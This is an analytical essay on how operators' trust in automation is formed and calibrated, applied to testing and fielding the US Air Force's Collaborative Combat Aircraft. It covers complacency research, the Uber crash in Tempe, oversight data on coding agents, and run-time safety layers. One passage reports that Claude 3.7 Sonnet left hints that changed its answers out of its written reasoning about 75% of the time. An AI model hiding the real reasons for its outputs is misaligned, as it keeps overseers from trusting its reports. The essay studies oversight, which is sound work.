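John Lee and Katrina See gave the standard account of this process in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They use "trust" to mean operator confidence, which they define as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve a goal in a situation where it might fail and the person would suffer for it. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People with too much trust misuse a system by relying on it where it fails, and people with too little leave a good system unused.

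An operator's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong in particular situations. If software keeps formation correctly 99% of the time in level flight and 80% of the time in turns, a pilot who expects 95% everywhere will be slightly too wary in level flight and far too relaxed in turns. Lee and See therefore also consider how finely trust varies with capability, and whether operators trust particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole.

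Benk and Sokol (2026) object in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers now apply calibration too widely. Calibration requires a stable reference point and some way of knowing which outputs were correct. Formation flying meets the second condition, since anyone can measure the distance between two jets. Tactics often don't meet it, because if a CCA breaks off an attack and everyone gets home, nobody may ever learn whether the attack would have succeeded. Frequent updates undermine the first condition because they change the competence that the pilot's trust is supposed to match.

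### How trust rises and falls

A simple model captures the usual pattern. Let *T* be an operator's trust on a scale from 0 to 1:

- after a success, *T* rises by *a*(1 − *T*)
- after a failure, *T* falls by *bT*

where *b* is larger than *a*. With invented values of 0.05 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*, an operator who starts at 0.5 reaches 0.82 after 20 successes, 0.96 after 50 and more than 0.99 after 100. One failure then cuts trust to about 0.75, and it takes another 32 successes to get back to 0.95. The climb is equally fast for a good system and a bad one, as long as the bad one happens not to fail.

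Reacting more strongly to failures may look like a bias, but someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would usually do it too. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for what a person should believe after seeing *c* successes and *f* failures:

*belief* = (*S* × *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Here *p*₀ is the person's initial estimate of how often the system succeeds, and *S* is the weight of that estimate, measured in trials. Someone who starts at 90%, with *S* equal to 10, should move up to 90.9% after one success or down to 81.8% after one failure. The failure moves the estimate nine times as far because the person thought it was one-ninth as likely as a success.

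The two models differ in the long run. Under the formula, one more trial hardly changes the trust of an operator who has seen a thousand. In the simple model, trust depends mostly on the last 50 or so trials, so an operator can largely forget an early failure.

How strongly people react to a poor result can also depend on what they think produced it. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers made larger corrections after poor forecasts from an AI system than after equally poor ones from a traditional model. Seeing an AI system succeed doesn't always make people trust it more. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people had a simulated session with a human course adviser. When the adviser made a mistake, people trusted the adviser less, but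 seeing an AI assistant correct it didn't make them trust the assistant more. Because each person had only one session, the experiment doesn't show whether repeated corrections would have changed this.

### Why watching is weak evidence

An operator who watches 100 trials of a system that fails once in 1,000 has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If the system fails once in 100, the chance is still 37%. A clean run of 100 is only about 2.5 times as likely with the better system. An operator who started out thinking the two systems equally likely should now be 71% sure it's the better one, and would need about 325 clean trials to be 95% sure. In the simple model, trust passes 0.99 long before that.

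Chance also leads operators of the same software to different conclusions about it. If 100 pilots each watch 100 trials of the system that fails once in 100, about 37 will see no failures, 37 will see one and 26 will see more. Some will trust the system and others will avoid it, and discussion may not resolve their disagreement. Their combined logs, with about 100 failures in 10,000 trials, would give a good estimate of the failure rate, but pilots may find that figure less convincing than their own flights.

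### What happened to trust in experiments

Kahr and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology have studied how trust develops over repeated use, in the laboratory and at work. For *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), they asked people to estimate the jail sentences in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. Some people got an accurate model and others an inaccurate one, and some got humanlike explanations. People trusted the accurate model more. Their stated trust in it rose over the 20 cases, but their reliance on its advice merely didn't decline.

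Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), brings together five such studies and finds that trust and reliance change differently over time. In one study, people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed. Across the studies, people didn't always adapt well to such changes, and early experiences could anchor their behaviour, so that they relied too much or too little on the AI for a time. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, though Kahr points out that this recovery of trust may not always be appropriate.

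The people with the longest exposure were logistics staff who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues report that these experts came to trust the system even though they could list its faults. Frequent attempts to improve it disrupted that trust because people no longer understood what it would do. The experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct when following them would have been hard on their colleagues, so counting overrides would have made them seem to distrust the system more than they did.

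Reliance can also grow while people feel less able to check the results. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. The share using AI every day rose from 52% to 96%, while confidence in being able to verify answers to the harder problems fell. On the most complex maths problem, only 48% of answers were right, and people's belief in their answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Each survey had only 21 to 36 participants, some people left or joined between surveys, and there was no comparison group. The study gives researchers a reason to look for this pattern among trained operators, but it is weak evidence that the pattern exists there.

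Experience sometimes fails to improve calibration. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in Britain judge an AI system that classified pictures of skin lesions. Each person saw 15 cases and rated how far they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that these ratings would move closer to the system's real performance with experience, but the ratings did not. Telling people at the start that small changes to a picture, such as blurring or rotation, could greatly alter the prediction did improve calibration, but only in the ratings of individual cases.

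This result is less surprising than it sounds, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants could learn little from fifteen repetitions. Many operators also work without knowing the right answers. For example, a pilot can see that a CCA has turned left but can't always tell whether it should have.

Biswas and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 240 people completed a total of 7,200 trials. In each trial, a person decided whether to use an AI system's help with grammar, travel planning or questions about images, learned whether the system had been right, and then gave a new estimate of its future accuracy. The estimate didn't change in 67% of trials. When it did change, the changes were close on average to what the formula recommends. Those trials scored 0.95 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.49 for all trials.

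Biswas and colleagues warn against treating every unchanged estimate as a failure to learn. People may have rounded their answers, and an expected success should hardly change a confident person's estimate. For example, someone who began at 90% and has since seen five successes should raise the estimate by less than half a percentage point after the sixth. Surprising results were more likely to change people's estimates. That is sensible, but it also means operators will seldom reconsider their estimates during a long run of smooth flights.

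### What DARPA measured in simulators and aircraft

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme behind the X-62A dogfights, aimed to measure pilots' trust as well as the agents' flying. According to DARPA's *ACE* page, it would "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust in combat autonomy. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, since a pilot who trusts an agent too much should trust it less.

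*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) illustrates how researchers gauged a pilot's trust in an AI agent. The pilot directs a wider mission while the aircraft dogfights largely by itself, and a tracker in the helmet follows the pilot's eyes. A pilot who trusts the agent should look mostly at the mission display, while one who doesn't should keep glancing outside. In Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, Javorsek said the programme also recorded the time between disengagements. Like miles per disengagement in cars, that figure also improves when the human stops watching.

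Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that a team led by the company SoarTech modelled pilots' trust from their interactions with the system and their physiological data. The team planned to compare that trust with the agents' actual capability next. Defence Connect reports that the Test Pilot School then held a "Trust Capstone" event in simulators in early 2023 and planned trust flights in the X-62A for later that year.

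*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, by Highland, Schnell and colleagues, describes the most informative published experiment. Nine pilots each took part in live-flight scenarios, managing a mission while monitoring an agent that flew their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded eye movements, mental workload and performance, and identified possible signs of trust that they could measure in real time. They left the question of whether the trust was appropriate, too high or too low to future work.

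In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a study partly funded by ACE, Smith and Schnell tested a system that helps pilots direct their attention. With it, pilots performed better, had a lower mental workload and trusted the autonomy more. The rise in trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before.

These studies offer ways to detect a pilot's trust without interrupting the pilot to ask about it. They don't show whether pilots' trust came closer to matching the agents' true reliability as the pilots flew with them more. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same pilots over many flights and compare their trust with the agents' known failure rate. They can't determine that rate from a few dozen flights with changing software.

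### When pilots ask for less data

The closest thing to such a history among CCA pilots is a remark in Cantwell's summary of the February 2026 panel. Pilots at first demanded as much information and detailed control as possible. As they gained confidence through repetition, especially in virtual environments, they wanted less data, which reduced their mental burden. Cantwell presents this as evidence that sets and reps build trust, but doesn't give the number of pilots or any measure of how well they supervised the jets.

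A pilot who asks for less data and reports more confidence may have learned what to ignore, or he may have stopped expecting the software to fail. A new pilot may watch every fuel figure and planned turn because he doesn't yet know which ones give early warning of trouble. With experience, he can watch the two or three that matter, and a simpler display leaves him more attention for the enemy. But a pilot who has never seen the software fail may also want less data, including the information that would reveal a failure.

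An experiment could test whether experienced pilots ask for less data because they have learned what to ignore. Testers could give them the full display on some simulated missions and the reduced one on others, insert faults without warning, and record how many they caught and how quickly. If pilots caught as many with the reduced display, they had learned what to ignore. Testers could also check whether pilots asked for more data again after a software update or in unfamiliar weather, as they should if they understand why they needed less.

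The remark is harder to interpret because much of the practice was virtual. A simulator contains only the faults that its builders put in or failed to notice, so a pilot may be right to want less data there but still need it in the air.

Giving every pilot all the data isn't a solution either, because nobody can watch several jets, a radar picture and an enemy at once. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people supervise machines, argued that researchers should call an operator complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would. When failures are rare and attention is limited, even the ideal observer checks seldom and will sometimes miss one. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove that the pilot was careless, because the air force may have given him more to watch than one person can manage.

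### Complacency and the crash in Tempe

Complacency can set in quickly, even when people know that the automation makes mistakes. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers in a simulated cockpit kept an aircraft on track and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They also had to catch any engine fault that the system missed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of these faults. When it alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%. Volunteers who only had to monitor the engines did well in both cases, so competition for attention was a large part of the problem. A pilot managing uncrewed jets from a fighter will also have many tasks competing for attention.

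In a 2010 review of the research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice cannot overcome it. Zhang, whose doctoral research included AI support for pilots who have to divert a flight, found that people were especially likely to rely too much on AI advice in hard decisions and after repeated use.

Failures are harder to notice when they are rare, even for people looking for them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for a tool in cluttered images similar to X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If the same is true of AI failures, each improvement that makes them rarer also makes the remaining ones a little easier to miss.

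On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's investigation found faults in the car, the company and the supervision of the car's operator. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it never correctly predicted her path because it discarded her previous movements each time the classification changed. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, a feature meant to prevent needless hard braking delayed its response by a second.

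The operator was there to catch such errors. She had driven the same route dozens of times with the automation on. She looked at her phone on and off throughout the trip, and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

It gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate ways to address their complacency. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Some months earlier, it had removed the second employee from each car, so nobody else was there to notice that the operator had stopped watching the road.

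She may have been lulled even though the cars often went wrong. The New York Times reported that month that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona. Most interventions presumably dealt with minor problems, and an operator who sees hundreds of those may come to assume that any failure will be minor, and so not expect the car to drive into someone.

### How experienced users supervise coding agents

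Coding agents provide much larger samples than test cars do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analyzed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks permission before actions such as changing a file or running a command, but users can have it approve everything automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

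Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance and so have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users still supervise the agent, but they have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble.

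The figures also fit less reassuring explanations. Someone who approves everything automatically can no longer refuse an action at a prompt, so some of the extra interruptions replace refusals. Experienced users may give the agent harder and longer tasks. If their turns were twice as long, interrupting 9% of them would mean fewer interruptions per minute than a beginner's 5%. People who disliked the agent's work probably left before reaching 750 sessions, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect who stayed. Most importantly, interruption counts don't measure how many mistakes users missed.

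Requiring approval for every action doesn't guarantee careful checking, either. Anthropic reported a month later that users approved 93% of requests. Those actions may all have been fine. But if only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves everything without reading will be right 99.9% of the time and get more done than a careful colleague. De Jong (2026) warns in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that prompts meant to make people think can lose their effect with repetition, as people learn to answer them without thinking.

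Anthropic's analysis also found that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These questions can direct a person's attention to the right place if the agent can detect its own uncertainty. They don't protect against mistakes the agent makes confidently, which is where a human supervisor is most needed.

Mistakes are usually less serious in programming than in flying, but the Claude Code figures still suggest that many operators in a large CCA force might give the software more freedom as they grew used to it, if left to choose. Their commanders would need to know whether the operators still caught its errors.

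### When repetition does teach

Repetition can produce well-founded confidence, and does so best when failures are frequent enough to see, obvious when they happen, and consistent enough that past failures help predict later ones. Suppose a jet comes too close in one turn out of ten and almost never otherwise. A pilot who watches 30 turns has a 96% chance of seeing this at least once and will see it three times on average. He will soon leave more room in turns and relax in level flight, which is the kind of specific trust that Lee and See recommend.

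PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment on whether one unreliable drone lowers pilots' trust in the others. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots took part in a cockpit simulator, according to Nordot's reprint of the article. They could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones, which suggests that experience can limit the effect. But the group was small, and the experiment tested whether pilots could spot differences among drones, which is easier than detecting a rare fault that all the drones share.

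The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which is already in service, meets the second condition unusually well. It takes over and pulls the aircraft up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, so the pilot knows at once that it has acted and can usually tell whether it needed to. According to slides published by the National Academies, Air Force researchers surveyed about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018 to learn what made them trust the system, and worked with engineers to improve it. Mission autonomy makes many more decisions, and few of them will be as easy for a pilot to judge.

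The test cycle makes the first and third conditions harder to meet. Engineers first repair the frequent, obvious faults, which operators could have learned to expect. The remaining faults are rarer and harder to see, and each update may change where they occur, as the earlier experiments on people working with updated programs showed. A pilot's experience is therefore most useful while the software is still fairly bad, and by the time the software is good, he may have learned only that it usually works.

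### Practising with deliberate failures

Trainers can deliberately cause some of the failures that operators haven't seen in ordinary use. Airlines have long used simulators to train pilots for engine fires and broken instruments, because few pilots will ever encounter either in flight.

Experiencing an automated system's errors also evidently makes operators check it more carefully than being warned about them does. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Half saw some wrong diagnoses during training, and the rest were only warned that the aid could be wrong. Those who had experienced its errors later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though they still didn't check everything they should have.

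Airport security services use a continuous version of the same idea. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real passengers' bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the added pictures. This makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep searching properly when targets became rare again.

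An air force could do the same in a CCA simulator by occasionally making a jet drift from its assigned airspace or report the wrong position. Doing this in flight would be riskier, since a pilot might swerve to avoid a jet that was never in the way. Trainers would also have to choose the fault rate carefully. Pilots who see a fault on every mission may come to distrust good software, so they need to know that the training rate is artificial and what the real rate is thought to be.

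Operators will become best at catching the kinds of fault that trainers thought to include. Each new version may fail in ways that the old exercises don't cover, so trainers would have to keep adding faults found in recent flights. The exercises would also show how many faults each pilot caught and how quickly, which is better evidence of how well he supervises the jets than how much he says he trusts them.

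## Giving an AI system more authority in steps

While pilots are still learning to supervise uncrewed jets, an air force has to decide what the jets may do. It usually allows very little at first and adds authority in steps. In the Mitchell Institute's *CCA and Pilots*, a podcast episode recorded shortly before the first prototype flew, former F-15 pilot Ray O'Mara says that tighter limits on a machine's decisions make it easier to build trust in it. A jet that may only fly between set points can fail in fewer ways than one that chooses its own tactics, so testers can check a larger share of the possible failures.

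On the same episode, Mike Benitez of Shield AI wanted to begin with routine tasks, using one pilot and one CCA, and then give the pilot a second. He warned against making a first flight and then joining Red Flag that Friday. The Air Force's tests in 2026 roughly followed the order he recommended.

### From first commands to a large exercise

Mission autonomy first flew on both prototypes in February. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026), an operator on the ground switched on Collins Aerospace's software in a YFQ-42A and sent it commands for more than four hours. The company says the jet followed them "with high accuracy" but doesn't say how many commands were sent or how it measured accuracy. On the YFQ-44A, Shield AI's software handled mission changes in flight and showed some "initial operational behaviors", which the company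 didn't describe (Taylor, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*, 2026).

On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that General Atomics traced the crash to an autopilot error involving the jet's weight and centre of gravity, and resumed flights after safety reviews and software changes. Colonel Helfrich said that the programme itself never paused (Defense Daily's *YFQ-42A Dark Merlin Resumes Flight Tests for CCA Program*).

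Apparently in the same week, Jensen's Experimental Operations Unit was flying the other design at Edwards Air Force Base. Military Times' *Air Force unit executes test of Anduril’s semiautonomous combat drone* describes operators using a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and take-off, and give the jet tasks in flight. A handful of maintainers with a couple of days' training prepared the jet between sorties. These details come from an Anduril vice president, who didn't say how many sorties the unit flew or how often it needed the company's help.

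In July a YFQ-44A fired its first missile, after earlier flights had checked how the jet handled with missiles attached and whether commands reached the weapon correctly. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile was inert and its target existed only in software. According to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*, the onboard software found the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course, and a person on the ground gave the order to fire. The shot tested the missile's release and the chain of commands leading to it. It couldn't show whether the jet would find a real enemy aircraft or tell it from a friendly one.

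Later that month the experimental unit took the YFQ-44A to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where airmen refuelled it, loaded inert missiles and launched it again. The unit also flew it alongside crewed aircraft (Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026)).

In the October test, an F-22 pilot directed only one uncrewed jet, a YFQ-44A. The Air Force didn't say which manoeuvres and combat tasks it performed or whose software flew it. In November Shield AI's software flew several jets in formation and had them carry out tactics for fighting beyond visual range (Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). By 1 December the YFQ-42A had fired a missile too, from its internal weapons bay and again at a digital target (Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A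 Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

Two days later, Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, reported that two jets of each design had flown about 1,785 miles from Creech to Florida. They were going to Emerald Flag, an exercise focused on networks and command links, where they would join a large force with crewed fighters for the first time. In September Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, had said that the jets' part would be small, but that such building blocks produce "intangibles like trust in the CCA". He also had questions that were easier to check, such as whether the radio worked and whether the jet responded properly when he pressed the button for "target". The Air Force had published no results when the jets arrived.

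### Deciding in advance what counts as a failure

Officials and companies presented each of these steps, except the crash, as a success. Readers can't judge how much these successes mean without knowing what results would have disappointed the testers. The Air Force may have set such criteria privately, since military test plans normally contain them, but it hasn't published any for these flights. The table lists some possible criteria.

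| Step | Failures to count | Result worth publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from the ground, February | The jet misreads, delays or ignores a command, or leaves its airspace | Errors per 100 commands |
| Operators' trials, April | An operator loads the wrong plan, or a company engineer has to step in | Share of sorties completed without help |
| First missile shot, July | The missile separates badly, or the jet fires without an order or after a cancelled one | Correct responses to orders to fire and to hold fire |
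| Control from an F-22, October | The jet does something the pilot didn't mean, or the pilot misses a threat while managing it | Misunderstood orders, and planted faults that the pilot caught |
| Formation and tactics, November | Two jets come too close, or both attack one target and leave another free | Closest approach, and targets left uncovered |
| Emerald Flag, December | A jet enters another aircraft's airspace, or does something unexpected when its link fails | Airspace violations per flight hour, and what happened after each lost link |

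Testers also need to decide beforehand how many failures would keep the jet at its current step. Otherwise they may see two dangerous approaches in 40, find a special reason for each, and advance the jet anyway. Even 40 approaches without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about one in 13. If testers have time for only 40, they should decide before flying whether that rate is acceptable for the next step.

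In the July shot, the jet fired when a person told it to. The orders to hold fire matter because a test of human control also has to include a person changing their mind, preferably at the last second and over a poor radio link.

### Including the hard cases

Much of the 2026 sequence took place in easy conditions, with a secluded range, digital targets and, in October, a single jet to direct. This is sensible for a first attempt, but repeated success in easy conditions adds little evidence about how a system would perform in harder ones.

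Suppose the jets lose their radio link on 5% of flights in service, and mishandle one loss in 25. If testers make 200 flights under exactly the conditions of service, about ten flights will lose the link, and there is a 66% chance that all ten will go well and the testers will miss the problem. If they deliberately cut the link on 100 of the flights, the chance of missing it falls below 2%.

The raw failure rate from those tests will be higher than the rate to expect in service, because half of the test flights lose the link, compared with 5% of flights in service. Testers correct for this by weighting the failure rate in each condition by how common that condition will be in service. If the jet fails on 4 of the 100 test flights with a lost link and on none of the others, the estimated failure rate in service is 5% of 4%, or one failure in 500 flights.

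Benitez says Shield AI searches for hard cases by randomly varying conditions across a very large number of simulations. That helps with conditions the simulator can represent. People still have to think of the rest, such as a pilot who gives two contradictory orders.

### A safety layer that stays fixed

Developers can test immature software more safely if a separate layer limits what it can do. On the X-62A, safety trips took control away from an AI agent that crossed a preset limit, so the engineers had to prove that the trips would work but not that each new agent was safe. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the trips let a team fly an agent, change it and fly the new one within hours without running into airworthiness or safety problems.

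Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. The learned software proposes a command, and a simpler program checks whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying it out. The command goes through if it passes this check; otherwise, the simpler program substitutes a safe manoeuvre or hands control to a person.

The limits need to be set carefully. A jet diving at 450 mph and 30 degrees that begins a 5 g pull-up after a one-second delay loses about 780 feet before it levels out. At 60 degrees it loses about 2,200 feet. A layer that takes over at a fixed height of 1,500 feet would therefore save the first jet but not the second. A better layer calculates the height it needs from the jet's speed and dive angle.

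Each time the layer trips, engineers also get evidence about the software above it from a failure that harmed nobody. They should watch for agents that trip the layer more and more often, because an agent trained with this protection may learn to depend on it.

On CCA, the flight autonomy does much of this work, and the April crash shows the risk of relying on it. This layer should have been the most dependable part of the aircraft, but the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot designed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. After the repair, the autopilot's record became more useful only to the extent that General Atomics did not change it further.

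No flight layer can check whether the jet is attacking the right target, so the programme relies on a person for that. DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) says the decision to release a weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator". This limit is strong if the operator has an independent view of the target, but weaker if all the operator's information comes from the jet.

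### When an update requires retesting

The Air Force can update software quickly and still keep stable records if it maintains two streams of software. Benitez, who used to fly operational tests, describes test aircraft carrying experimental versions while engineers fix bugs and run regression tests. The engineers then lock one version and send it to the fleet. Jensen's overnight corrections would suit the test aircraft much better than the fleet.

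The amount of retesting should depend on which part changed. After a change to the mission autonomy, engineers can run the stored cases, compare the new version's decisions with the old one's, and fly it for a while at the next lower level of authority. After a change to the flight autonomy, they have more to repeat, because every earlier test of the mission autonomy relied on it. A new weapon can matter as much as new code. When the YFQ-42A dropped a missile from its bay, the aircraft's weight and balance changed in flight, and the April error involved those same quantities.

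The size of an edit to a learned model is a poor guide to the size of its effects. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came from an update to how its cars predicted traffic. Any retraining should therefore count as a change to everything the model does.

### Debriefing the software

Pilots learn a lot from the debrief after a flight, and the Air Force wants CCA to take part. O'Mara says a human crew reconstructs what happened, compares it with the plan, finds where the two diverged and asks why. Some divergences turn out to be good decisions, and sometimes the plan was bad. Benitez sorts mistakes into errors of perception, decision and action, and says developers divide mission autonomy in almost the same way.

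Software has an advantage in the first stage because it can log everything it received and every command it gave. Working out why a loss happened is harder, because a log shows the order of events but not which of them caused the loss. Benitez points out that the cause may come five and a half minutes before the loss, with four other conditions contributing.

Another difficulty is that the language model Jensen hopes to use to question the jet wouldn't be the program that flew it. It would read the log and write a plausible explanation of what the jet did. Even a model explaining its own answer can leave out the real reason. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. Later models may do better, but an air force would have to measure that for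 its own system.

Engineers can check an explanation by testing its predictions. If the explanation in the debrief is that the jet turned left to avoid a missile, they can replay the flight in simulation without the missile. If the jet still turns left, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Pilots should see how often explanations pass such checks.

Heather Penney, the podcast's host, raised a different worry. Pilots sharpen their judgement by reconstructing a fight themselves, and might lose some of that skill if a machine always did it for them. O'Mara suggested using evidence to settle the question.

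### Directive 3000.09 and the independent testers

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, already requires some of this for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Realistic testing must show that the weapons work as expected against adaptive opponents who use practical countermeasures, and that they are robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the harm from them. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status, and they must know how to switch its functions on and off.

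Any change to the system after initial operational testing requires new checks, including regression tests, that the safety features still work. These tests must identify new operating states and changes in how the system moves between them. This requirement suits software with a fixed list of modes, but a retrained model may keep the same modes and behave differently within each, so testers could follow the requirement as written and still miss the change.

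The US directive on autonomous weapons does not forbid autonomous weapon release, although New Atlas cites such a ban to explain why a human gave the order to fire in July. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most weapons that would select and engage targets by themselves, once before development and again before fielding. The CCA programme made its own promise that a person will decide every shot.

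The current text dates from January 2023 and was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing its agreement with the Pentagon. The defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress but must notify the defence committees.

The rules also depend on someone checking compliance. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give the Pentagon and Congress an assessment of weapons tests that was independent of the military services. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said this would save more than $300 million a year and help deploy weapons faster. Critics in Congress said the office might no longer be able to oversee important programmes properly.

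The services' own testers do most of the testing, so it continued after the cut, but with fewer outsiders to question test plans and challenge a favourable reading of the results. At Creech, the Air Force's operational testers observed the exercise under a new rapid process, and their commander said they could gather data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process" (MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*). Those testers are separate from the office that buys the jets, but they answer to the Air Force's chief of staff, who has publicly championed the programme.

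### Fielding early

There are good reasons to give operators the aircraft early. They use equipment in ways its designers didn't expect, and a fault does much less harm when a squadron in Nevada finds it than when it is found in a war. More aircraft also mean more flight hours and more chances to see rare failures. Helfrich says that putting operators beside the buyers lets the Air Force "trade operational risk with acquisition risk in real-time", which in practice can mean accepting an imperfect jet now to avoid buying the wrong one later.

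The danger is that officials will interpret the tests to suit the schedule. The Air Force awarded production contracts for both designs in June, two months after one of them had crashed and a month before either had fired a missile. General White then said that the July shot "demonstrates program maturity". One successful shot is very weak evidence of maturity, and officials who have promised 500 aircraft by 2032 have good reason to interpret it generously. Budget cuts may add to the pressure to accept weak evidence. MeriTalk reports that the House voted to cut the programme's research and development funds, which pay for much of the testing, by nearly $137 million, or about a tenth of the request.

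The crash shows that a bad enough failure can still stop flights. Smaller failures are a better test of officials' discipline, because officials can overlook them without outsiders noticing. If a jet strays into a fighter's airspace at Emerald Flag, the Air Force can keep buying aircraft while keeping that version from flying close to crewed fighters until new tests support allowing it. Early fielding is much easier to defend when the Air Force can decide the jet's authority separately from its delivery date.
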